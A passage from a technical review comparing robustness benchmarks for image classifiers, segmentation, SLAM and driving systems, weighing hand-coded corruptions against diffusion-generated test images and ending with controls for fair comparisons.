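| Training method | ImageNet-C error (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.74 | 10.22% |
| SIN | 78.45 | 8.81% |
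| ANT | 76.74 | 10.09% |
| AugMix | 74.70 | 8.75% |
| DeepAugment | 70.31 | 9.37% |

All four variants improved on ImageNet-C and did slightly worse on ImageNet-D. The ordinary network moves from last place to first, a difference of 4. The other differences are 0 for SIN, 1 for ANT, 3 for AugMix and 2 for DeepAugment, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6(16+0+1+9+4)}{5 \times 24} = -0.5.$$

One of the reference models was an ordinary ResNet-50, so the selection should have lowered the ordinary network's score and probably doesn't explain its first place. But the comparison covers only five models, and their ImageNet-D scores span 1.5 points near the bottom of the scale. The result suggests that gains against noise and blur don't necessarily help with strange backgrounds and materials, which is a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet-C does not represent real robustness.

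Another experiment suggests that some of ImageNet-D's difficulty is specific to generated pictures. Further training on easy generated images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.9%, while training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs of everyday objects, the generated training images raised accuracy by less than 5 points. The network had learned something useful about real objects, but much more about Stable Diffusion's pictures, or about the particular backgrounds and textures in the prompts.

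### Comparing each edit with its original

Without selection, the measured falls are much smaller. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, edited real photographs without consulting the models under test, and they kept each original for comparison. Their method has four steps:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image (a painting instead of a photograph, for example). A filter rejects captions that alter the labelled object.
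3. Stable Diffusion works back from the photograph to a noise pattern that reproduces it, then generates the picture again with the new caption.
4. CLIP checks that the picture has changed in the same way as the caption.

In one example, changing the breed of the dogs pulling a sled from husky to schnauzer made a ResNet-50 stop recognising the dog sled.

As a control, Prabhu and colleagues also regenerated the photographs with the caption unchanged. The last two columns below show accuracy after replacing a random word in the caption and after LANCE's deliberate edits.

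| Model | Original | Regenerated | Random word | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Turning the photographs into generated pictures changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so it does not explain the falls of 4.2 to 8.0 points. Edits that made the original label wrong might explain part of them. Fifteen people looked at 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If the other 5% counted as errors, ConvNeXt would lose about 4.3 points ($85.4 \times 0.05$), which is its entire fall. ResNet-50 would lose 4.0 of its 5.8 points, but CLIP only 2.8 of its 8.0. In one such error, shown by Prabhu and colleagues, an edit to an image of the class "space bar" replaced the typewriter with a stapler.

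The edits barely changed the ranking. ConvNeXt and ViT-B tied on the original images, and ConvNeXt scored 2.2 points higher on the edited ones, a difference of about 17 of the 781 images. The images covered only 15 classes, which Prabhu and colleagues chose because models were known to rely on misleading context when classifying them.

A year later, ImageNet-D covered many more objects and settings but dropped the matching original images, so nobody can tell whether a model would have recognised the same backpack in an ordinary room. CNS-Bench restored the matching originals and replaced the single edit with a series of increasingly strong ones.

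### Gradual changes in CNS-Bench

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues built *CNS-Bench* from 100 ImageNet classes and 14 kinds of change. Eight are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

They first adjusted Stable Diffusion to draw each class more as it appears in ImageNet, by learning a new "word" for the class from ImageNet photographs. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered generated images from 68% to 74%. For every pair of class and change, they then trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that pushes the generator from "dog" towards "dog in heavy snow", for example. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's original weights, the altered generator uses

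$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where $s$ is the severity. At $s = 0$ the picture is unaltered, and the benchmark goes up to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The starting noise stays the same at every severity. The adapter is also switched off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which settle the layout, so the dog usually keeps its position while the snow builds up.

A strong adapter can destroy the object, so Dünkel and colleagues filter the images automatically. Two checks use CLIP to compare the picture with descriptions of the class. Two more compare it with the unaltered picture, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The filter drops a picture that fails at least two checks. On human-labelled images, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only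 CLIP's match between picture and text, as LANCE did, wrongly removed 36% of the good ones.

Dünkel and colleagues kept a series only if its images passed at every severity, which left 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images. Two people then checked each of 300 images from the final set and found three that no longer showed their class.

The graded series makes it possible to find a *failure point*, the lowest severity at which a model first gets a particular picture wrong:

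$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

Here $X(s)$ is the picture at severity $s$ and $c$ is its class. If a classifier recognises a dog up to $s = 1.5$ and first misses it at 2, the failure point is 2. Failures increased gradually with severity for snow, but most failures for the cartoon style occurred at around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that this may be because ImageNet has a class called "comic book". If so, some of these failures are disputable, since "comic book" is arguably a reasonable label for a cartoon dog.

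The benchmark results cover more than 40 classifiers, and the table gives accuracy for five of them, averaged over all 14 changes. DeiT3 is a vision transformer with a newer training recipe, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

| Model | $s=0$ | $s=1$ | $s=1.5$ | $s=2$ | $s=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
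| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| DINOv2 (large) | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

Accuracy changes little at severities up to $s = 1$, partly because the change to the image is often hard to see. People could clearly identify it in only 24% of images at $s = 1$, compared with 84% at $s = 2.5$. An average over all severities therefore includes many images that barely test how models handle snow or fog.

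CLIP is last of the five on unaltered images and second at the strongest setting. The order also depends on the kind of change. For the cartoon style, different network designs ranked the same at every severity. For the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer did best at low severity and fell behind the others at high severity. Dünkel and colleagues found that rankings also changed when they applied ImageNet-C's contrast effect at seven strengths, so generated images are not the cause of this instability.

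They conclude from their averages that VMamba, a newer design called a state-space model, is more robust than transformers and convolutional networks, but the evidence is thin. VMamba's relative corruption error was 0.574, against 0.610 for DeiT3 and 0.926 for an ordinary vision transformer. DeiT3 and the ordinary transformer have much the same design, so the training recipe made a far larger difference than the choice between VMamba and DeiT3.

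CLIP and DINOv2 lost the least accuracy in the table, but the filter also uses their features to select which images to keep. It may therefore have removed images that they would have misclassified. ImageNet-D has the opposite problem, because its selection removed every image that the reference models classified correctly. Dünkel and colleagues left ImageNet-trained networks out of the filter to avoid favouring them, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell by similar amounts on the filtered images and on those that people had approved. The same comparison for CLIP and DINOv2 would show how much of their lead comes from the filter.

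### Is ImageNet-C too easy?

Li and colleagues claim that ImageNet-C is now familiar to web-trained models. As part of their evidence, they searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also built a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, on which current models kept high accuracy even at the strongest settings.

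"Too easy" describes the average score, but some corruptions still lower accuracy a lot. Liu and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of ordinary image change and found them generally not robust. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the images in two question-answering tests for vision-language models. Even the mildest glass-like blur lowered accuracy on one of the tests by about 8 points on average, and some resampling and warping effects lowered it by up to 34. Mild spatial changes often did more damage than colour or lighting changes that looked severe.

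### New artificial distortions in LAION-C

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. All of them are hand-coded:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with part of another photograph that has a similar average colour.
- *Glitched* shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short strokes.
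- *Geometric shapes* covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- *Stickers* covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- *Luminance checkerboard* lightens and darkens alternate squares.

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which made 131,040 images.

LAION-C images appear to be less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C images. The Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION, calculated with CLIP features, is about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also score lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, because a distortion can lower scores just by hiding most of the object.

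LAION-C certainly separates models. Of 58 tested, these are some that differ little on ordinary photographs:

| Model | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| EVA (giant) | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-L, trained first as part of CLIP | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, trained first on LAION | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 82.3% | 33.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% |

ViT-L and ConvNeXt-B are 0.7 points apart on ImageNet and 15.5 points apart on LAION-C. Li and colleagues also report that scores among nine LAION-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. The 27-point figure probably includes differences between distortion strengths as well as between models. The overall scores of the four LAION-trained models in their main results have a standard deviation of only about 10 points.

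For 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C had a Kendall's tau of 0.66. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share in opposite orders. If there were no ties, 83% of the 780 pairs kept their order and about 130 were reversed. Two hand-coded benchmarks can therefore rank many models differently, so a disagreement between a learned and a hand-coded benchmark is not necessarily due to the learned generator.

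### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen people took the same 16-way test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to click an answer. They received small bonuses for accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. GPT-4o, now several generations old, was tested on a subset of the images.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Best model |
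|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 98.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. Their overall figure for the "best human observer", 55.2%, is the average of the best human score on each of the six distortions. No single person achieved it, because each participant saw only two distortions. This makes the comparison harder for the models, but EVA still beat the figure by 12 points. However, the time limit favoured the models, since people might have recognised more objects with longer to look.

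The human results also raise a question about validity, because Li and colleagues deliberately set the top strengths so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object. As they acknowledge, a model that still answers correctly may be using the visible background, so part of its high score may come from relying on background, which other testers treat as a fault.

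Li and colleagues show that the distorted images still contain usable information. After they trained a large vision transformer on the same distortions, its accuracy on images with the strongest vertical lines rose from 19% to 90%. This shows that a model can learn to classify the images, but not that people can recognise them. LAION-C's developers could address this by reporting separate scores for images that most people recognised.

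LAION-C is strong evidence that fixed rules can still produce demanding tests without the side effects of a learned generator. But its distortions, such as covering a picture of a dog with 1,200 stickers, have little connection with ordinary use. Li and colleagues intend the benchmark as a stand-in for unexpected problems in general, which assumes that a model that performs well on images covered with stickers will also handle an unfamiliar sensor fault.

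### What a ranking leaves open

Even on the same images, model rankings can depend on the score. In CNS-Bench, ConvNeXt-B makes fewer mistakes than CLIP (ViT-L/14), with a plain corruption error of 0.359 against 0.445. But CLIP loses much less accuracy as the changes get stronger. Its relative corruption error, which subtracts errors on unaltered images, is 0.228, against 0.686 for ConvNeXt-B. The relative score also ranks DeiT3 ahead of ConvNeXt, but the order reverses when Dünkel and colleagues remove the part of each score predicted by accuracy on unaltered images.

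Which model is better for a particular use depends on how often each condition occurs. On CNS-Bench, ConvNeXt-B is 6 points better than CLIP on unaltered images ($s = 0$) and 3 points worse on strongly altered ones ($s = 2.5$). If all the images in use were like one of these two kinds, CLIP would make fewer mistakes only when more than two thirds of them were strongly altered.

None of these benchmarks ranks the same models on both hand-coded snow and snow of similar strength from a learned generator, which would compare the two kinds of generator more directly. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D differ in what they change as well as in how they make the images, so their opposite rankings of the five ResNet-50s may not be due to the generator. Even the more direct comparison would show only whether the two rankings differ, and real photographs of snow would still be needed to tell which ranking is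 right.

Dünkel and colleagues made a small check of this kind with OOD-CV, a benchmark that includes real photographs taken in bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ten object classes and generated images of the same classes in snow, rain and fog. The classifier was about 95% accurate on the generated images up to a severity of 1.5, and less accurate above that. On real photographs it scored 70% with snow, 66% with rain and 63% with fog, though the fog score comes from only 24 photographs. It scored higher than this even on the strongest generated weather. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, such as low quality and partly hidden objects. That is plausible, but photographs from a camera in use will have those problems too. The generated images overstated this classifier's accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would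 have ranked several models correctly, because it is reported for only one.

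## Whether test failures carry over to real photographs and driving

By 2020, researchers had found many ways to improve a model's score on coded corruptions, but they didn't know whether the gains also helped on unaltered photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by running 204 ImageNet models through 213 test settings. Their altered images included 38 coded corruptions, adversarial noise and pictures redrawn in an artistic style. Their natural tests used only unmodified photographs, from sets such as ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set.

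### Separating robustness from accuracy

More accurate models usually do better on any new set of photographs, so raw scores on the new set mostly reward accuracy. Taori and colleagues correct for this with *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new images. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy expected on the new images for an ordinary model with the same $\text{acc}_1$. The estimate of $\beta$ comes from 78 ImageNet models trained without any special method for robustness.

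In their example, model A scores 80% on the standard images and 75% on the new ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose that ordinary models that score 80% on the standard images usually score 68% on the new ones, and those that score 90% usually score 80% (the 68% and 80% for the new images are invented). A then has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4, although B scores higher on the new images. A third model that scored 90% and 80% would beat both on the new images, but its effective robustness would be zero because it would only match the usual score for ordinary models with its standard accuracy.

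Among models with extra training data or a special method for robustness, effective robustness to coded corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial noise, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness on natural photographs better than the average across corruptions did, but models trained on brightness changes or blur were still not much more robust on those photographs.

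Training on larger and more varied collections of photographs helped most, but only a little. In the best case, it reduced the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million images showed no improvement.

These results are good evidence against treating an average over many corruptions as a measure of general robustness. They also give a reason to doubt LAION-C's premise that odd distortions can stand in for unexpected problems. They are weaker evidence about whether artificial fog predicts failures in real fog, because ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same kinds of object, without unusually much fog, noise or blur.

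The results also depend on which natural test is used. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on hand-coded perturbations can therefore help with some natural shifts.

### Coded weather and real weather on the same roads

A closer test compares each coded effect with the real condition it imitates. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this with semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the area that either covers, then averages the results over all classes.

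All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather. Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of network design and backbone (the part that extracts features from the image). They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes photographs at severity 3, and compared each model's scores on these images with its scores on the real fog, rain, snow and night scenes in ACDC. The table gives the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

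| Coded corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that coded corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. The other rows make this conclusion hard to accept for any particular condition. For example, with 26 models, the 95% interval for the fog correlation runs from roughly 0 to 0.65.

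ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, while night makes them darker. This explains the brightness result, since that row doesn't test a coded imitation of night. A program that darkened the picture and added sensor noise might do better.

### How much of the agreement is general quality

The 0.759 comes from raw mIoU scores, so part of it must reflect the fact that some models are better than others in any weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, finds some correlation between segmentation models' scores on clean images and their worst scores under coded corruptions. The standard way to remove a shared influence is a partial correlation:

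$$r_{SR \cdot C} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}$$

$S$ is the score on synthetic images, $R$ the score on real bad weather and $C$ the score on clean images. If the clean score had a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, the 0.759 would shrink to

$$\frac{0.759 - 0.64}{0.36} \approx 0.33.$$

If the two correlations were 0.5, the result would be 0.68. Snow would still have a partial correlation of 0.63 under the first assumption, so general quality is unlikely to fully explain the snow result.

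Agnihotri and colleagues don't control for clean scores, but another study suggests how well those scores alone might predict performance in real conditions. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested 40 models trained on Cityscapes. Scores on unaltered Cityscapes photographs had a correlation of 0.78 with scores in real fog, but less than 0.43 with scores in real night scenes. The models' ranking in fog therefore mostly follows from their performance in clear weather. Clean scores are a poor guide to performance at night, so a synthetic test can add much more information there.

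### Learned and coded images against the same real scenes

Loiseau and colleagues also directly compared learned and hand-coded test images, judging both against real ACDC photographs. Their generator is Stable Diffusion with an added network, ControlNet, that makes the image follow a map of where the road, cars and people should be. They trained ControlNet only on Cityscapes. To make a test image, they gave the generator the label map of a Cityscapes scene and a caption ending in, for example, "in fog" or "in night". The map also served as the correct answer. The method needs no photographs of the tested condition, and about 500 generated images were enough for a stable result.

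The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger version. The comparison images came from a hand-coded, physics-based fog program and from TSIT, a GAN trained on real bad-weather photographs. The figures are correlations with mIoU on the real photographs.

| Test images | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C fog (coded) | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Physics-based fog (coded) | 0.82 | – | – | – |
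| TSIT | – | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Testing with ImageNet-C's fog ranked the models less well than testing with the unaltered photographs (0.70 against 0.78). Stable Diffusion 1.5 was no better than the unaltered photographs either. The physics-based program did better than both ImageNet-C's fog and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only SDXL did better than the program. For fog, a well-made coded effect was therefore more useful than a mediocre learned generator. Loiseau and colleagues agree that such programs deserve more work, but add that each one takes expert knowledge of one condition, whereas a tester can use a text prompt to request a flooded street or a burning building.

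With 40 models, differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. The models are also not independent, since many are larger and smaller versions of the same design. The gap between ImageNet-C fog and SDXL is large enough to take seriously, but it was measured in only one condition. Some of SDXL's advantage could also come from how well models handle generated images of any kind. Testing the models on clear-weather streets from the same generator would show whether it does.

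The correlation for ImageNet-C fog was 0.70 here and 0.349 in Agnihotri and colleagues' study, although both studies used Cityscapes photographs and real ACDC fog. They tested different models and may have applied the synthetic fog at different severities. Sampling error alone could account for much of the gap. One correlation for one corruption is too little for a developer to base the choice of test on.

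The other direct comparison, the chest X-ray study by Stammel and colleagues, also favoured a learned generator. Both studies compare average scores, so they don't show whether a model makes the same individual mistakes on the synthetic images as on the real ones.

Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated images to correct models' confidence, which is often too high in bad weather. A standard correction rescales confidence using labelled examples. Using generated fog, rain, snow and night scenes as the examples improved the confidence estimates of at least 90% of the 40 models on the matching real photographs. Clear-weather photographs worked noticeably less well.

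### Realistic images and useful predictions

In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, hand-coded snow had the highest correlation with real weather, and hand-coded fog had one of the lowest. But the judges used by Ruck and colleagues found rule-based fog more realistic than rule-based snow, accepting more than 60% of the fog images and at most 8% of the snow images.

Ruck and colleagues did not use ImageNet-C's code, and the two studies altered different photographs. Nobody has rated the realism of the exact images that produced the 0.867. But Agnihotri and colleagues note that their coded snow looks different from real snow to a human observer.

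A possible explanation is that people and segmentation models respond to different features of an image. A person notices that the snow hasn't settled on the ground, while a model's errors may come mainly from white specks and faded colours, which a crude program can reproduce. Fog would have the opposite problem. An even haze looks roughly right to a person, but it ignores distance, which affects which cars a model can still detect and therefore its score.

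Loiseau and colleagues also found that more realistic images did not always better predict models' scores on real photographs. They tested realism and prediction on the same images, measuring realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance from real photographs, where lower is closer. For fog, Stable Diffusion 1.5's images were by far the closest at 163, against 183 for the physics-based program and 185 for unaltered Cityscapes photographs, but they were no better than either for ranking models. For night, TSIT's images were further from real night scenes than ordinary daytime photographs were (254 against 237), yet models' scores on them had a correlation of 0.83 with real scores, almost the same as for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

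The distance is a rough measure of realism, partly because Cityscapes and ACDC scenes have different layouts. Even so, a tester who picked the fog images with the lowest distance would not have picked the most useful ones. *CrowdCC* (2026) is a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds. Its developers adjusted their synthetic rain and snow until two image statistics for each condition fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real photographs. They state that this checks only appearance, not whether the models' ranking would carry over to real weather.

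### Camera tracking in rain and evening light

Monocular SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) estimates a camera's path from its video while mapping the surroundings. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) compared three such systems. ORB-SLAM2 tracks distinctive points chosen by hand-written rules. DPVO and DROID-SLAM use neural networks to match parts of the image from frame to frame.

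The researchers made 115 altered versions of one drive from KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings. They applied 23 coded effects at five severities each: 13 simple image changes such as noise and brightness, 7 effects such as fog and rain that account for the scene's depth where it matters, and 3 combinations. The error is the typical distance in metres between the estimated and true camera positions after the two paths are aligned as closely as possible.

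ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 62 of 101 attempts, and never with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow. DPVO and DROID-SLAM always returned a path, but under the depth-aware and combined effects it was often more than 100 metres off. A car can switch to another sensor when tracking stops, but it may have no warning when the path it receives is wrong.

Thomas and colleagues report these two kinds of failure only for the altered recordings, so it remains untested whether real weather produces them too. For real weather, they compare the accuracy of DPVO and DROID-SLAM on recordings from 4Seasons, a collection of drives at different times of year.

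| Real condition | Coded test | Better on coded test | Better on real recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | rain with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Winter morning | fog with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
| Cloudy evening | brightness with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | DPVO by 10.9 m |

The coded tests ranked the two systems in the same order as the real drives in two of three conditions. Random guessing would match in at least two conditions half the time. Each condition had a single run, and the real drives followed different routes with a different camera, so this is weak evidence that the coded tests can choose the right system.

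In the hand-coded tests, which system was more accurate depended on the type of effect. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons with simple image changes, while DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 with depth-aware effects and in 14 of 15 with combinations. Thomas and colleagues argue that testers should prefer effects with a more realistic physical structure. The rain result supports this, but the evening result doesn't. DPVO was more accurate in the real evening test and under plain brightness and contrast changes at every severity, whereas DROID-SLAM was more accurate under the more elaborate low-light effect. The plain changes may have matched the real evening result by chance.

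The severity scale was also unreliable. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as the depth-aware rain increased from level 1 to level 5, so a tester could not use these results to find a severity above which failures begin.

### When the output changes the next image

The tests so far use fixed images or recordings. In a driving system, each steering command affects where the car goes and so what the camera sees next, which is called a closed loop. The system may correct a small error at the next frame, or the error may grow until the car leaves the road. Accuracy on separate images can't show which will happen.

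Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, applied 32 kinds of coded change to a segmentation model and to a driving network. The segmentation model, SegFormer, labelled separate computer-rendered images. The driving network, DAVE-2, controlled steering and speed on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. For severity, the researchers increased each change until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five steps. These are some of the averages over the five steps:

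| Change | SegFormer overlap score | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise and an effect that blends parts of the picture did the most damage to SegFormer, but impulse noise hardly affected the driving. Snow barely changed SegFormer's score but made DAVE-2 fail on 70% of its Udacity drives. The two models do different jobs, so the closed loop is only one possible reason for the difference. A developer still couldn't have predicted from the segmentation scores which changes would send the car off the road.

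The results also differed between the two simulators. Of the 33 changes, counting increases and decreases in saturation separately, 15 reduced the completion rate below 80% in Udacity and 8 in Donkey Car, but only 6 did so in both. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the simulators model a car's movement. There is little reason to assume that a failure will carry over to a real road if it doesn't carry over to another simulator.

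Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained DAVE-2 on altered images and tested it in the Udacity simulator's own weather. Its completion rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. It also rose from 64% to 78% in normal conditions, and the retraining used new roads, so some of the improvement may come from training on more roads. Retraining a second network on the same roads without altering the images would have isolated the effect of the alterations. As Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge, gains in simulated weather may not appear in real weather.

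The benchmark contains no images from learned generators. Lambertenghi and colleagues looked at two kinds, artistic style transfer and a network that translates one type of scene into another, but rejected both because they distorted the road or were unsuitable for general driving scenes.

### Diffusion models inside a simulator

Stocco, Baresi, Hu and one other researcher had used learned generators for the same purpose with more success in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. They intercepted each picture from the simulated camera and redrew it as a forest, a desert or a dust storm before it reached the driving network. The simulator still calculated how the car moved. They left out snow and rain because the original steering command might no longer be correct on a slippery road.

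The pictures were redrawn in three ways. The first gives InstructPix2Pix a written instruction. The second, inpainting, keeps the road's pixels and uses Stable Diffusion to replace everything else. The third adds a step to inpainting that lightly redraws the whole picture, guided by the original's outlines, to blend the parts together.

A separate network then marks the road in the original and the redrawn picture, and the program discards the new picture if the two outlines differ too much. People checked 108 pairs and reached a clear verdict on 87. The program had accepted 51 of those 87, and people said the road had changed in 3 of the 51. The published error rate of 3% divides those 3 by all 87 pairs, but about 6% of the accepted pictures were wrong. The program also rejected 16 of the 64 pictures in which the road hadn't changed, which wastes time but doesn't create false failures.

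Baresi and colleagues tested four driving networks in nine conditions with each method. They counted a collision or a departure from the lane as a failure. The failure counts below are sums of their published results.

| Method | Failures | Images rejected by the road check | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 411 | about 48% | 76.9 min |
| Inpainting | 97 | under 1% | 53.2 min |
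| Inpainting with blending | 92 | 12% | 74.1 min |

The 600 failures are about 20 times the 31 found with the simulator's built-in conditions, but the two sets of conditions were not matched for difficulty. Dust storms, forests and night scenes, which differed most from the networks' training images, produced 363 of the 600. In familiar conditions such as summer and sunshine, the redrawn images exposed no more problems than the simulator's own.

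More than two thirds of the failures came from the images made with written instructions, which people had rated the least realistic of the three kinds. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lack of realism may itself mislead the driving networks, and note that these images were also the furthest from the training data. Ranking the methods by failure count alone would therefore have put the least realistic images first. The blended images, which people rated the most realistic, led to the fewest failures, though almost as many as plain inpainting.

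Redrawing a picture with a diffusion model took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds, so the simulator had to pause at every step, and a run that normally lasts 15.7 minutes took 53 to 77. To avoid this, Baresi and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate the diffusion models' output. With a small network, each image took 12 milliseconds and a run took 16.0 minutes. However, each combination of condition and method needed its own network, and training 36 of them took more than 150 hours of graphics-card time. Most of the hand-coded changes that Lambertenghi and colleagues timed took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor and needed no training.

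Baresi and colleagues also ran a harder test in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, with InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with a laser scanner. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit nothing without redrawn images, but ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles with them. The program checked that traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians kept their outlines, which would not reveal whether a light had changed colour. If the generator faded or recoloured some of the lights, InterFuser may have responded correctly to the images it received, so someone would have to inspect the frames before counting those 25 as faults.

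## How to run a fair comparison

Many published comparisons can't show whether the source of the images made the difference, because the search, the seeds or the strength of the edit changed along with it. A fair comparison holds everything else constant. These are the main controls and the error that each one prevents:

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the generator, prompts, filters and scoring rules on pilot images | Picking the set-up that happens to give the preferred result |
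| Use the same seeds, tested models and target condition | Mistaking easy seeds or a weak model for a good generator |
| Run random and guided versions of both methods on equal budgets | Crediting the generator with the effect of the search |
| Pass each seed through the generator without the edit | Counting failures that artefacts caused |
| Match severity by a physical quantity or by human recognition | Comparing a faint edit with a drastic one |
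| Have people label failures and a sample of passes, blind | Counting the model's correct answers as failures |
| Group failures by fault, then repair the faults | Counting one weakness many times |
| Repeat the whole procedure and compare results seed by seed | Mistaking luck for a difference |
| Hold back real photographs until the end | Rewarding tests whose failures never occur in use |

### Choices to make before the test

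Testers should pick the seeds before running either method and keep every seed in the results. If a generator can't produce a usable image from a seed, that seed should count as one where the method found nothing. Otherwise a generator that works on only 14 of 100 seeds can look excellent because the other 86 are left out of its score.

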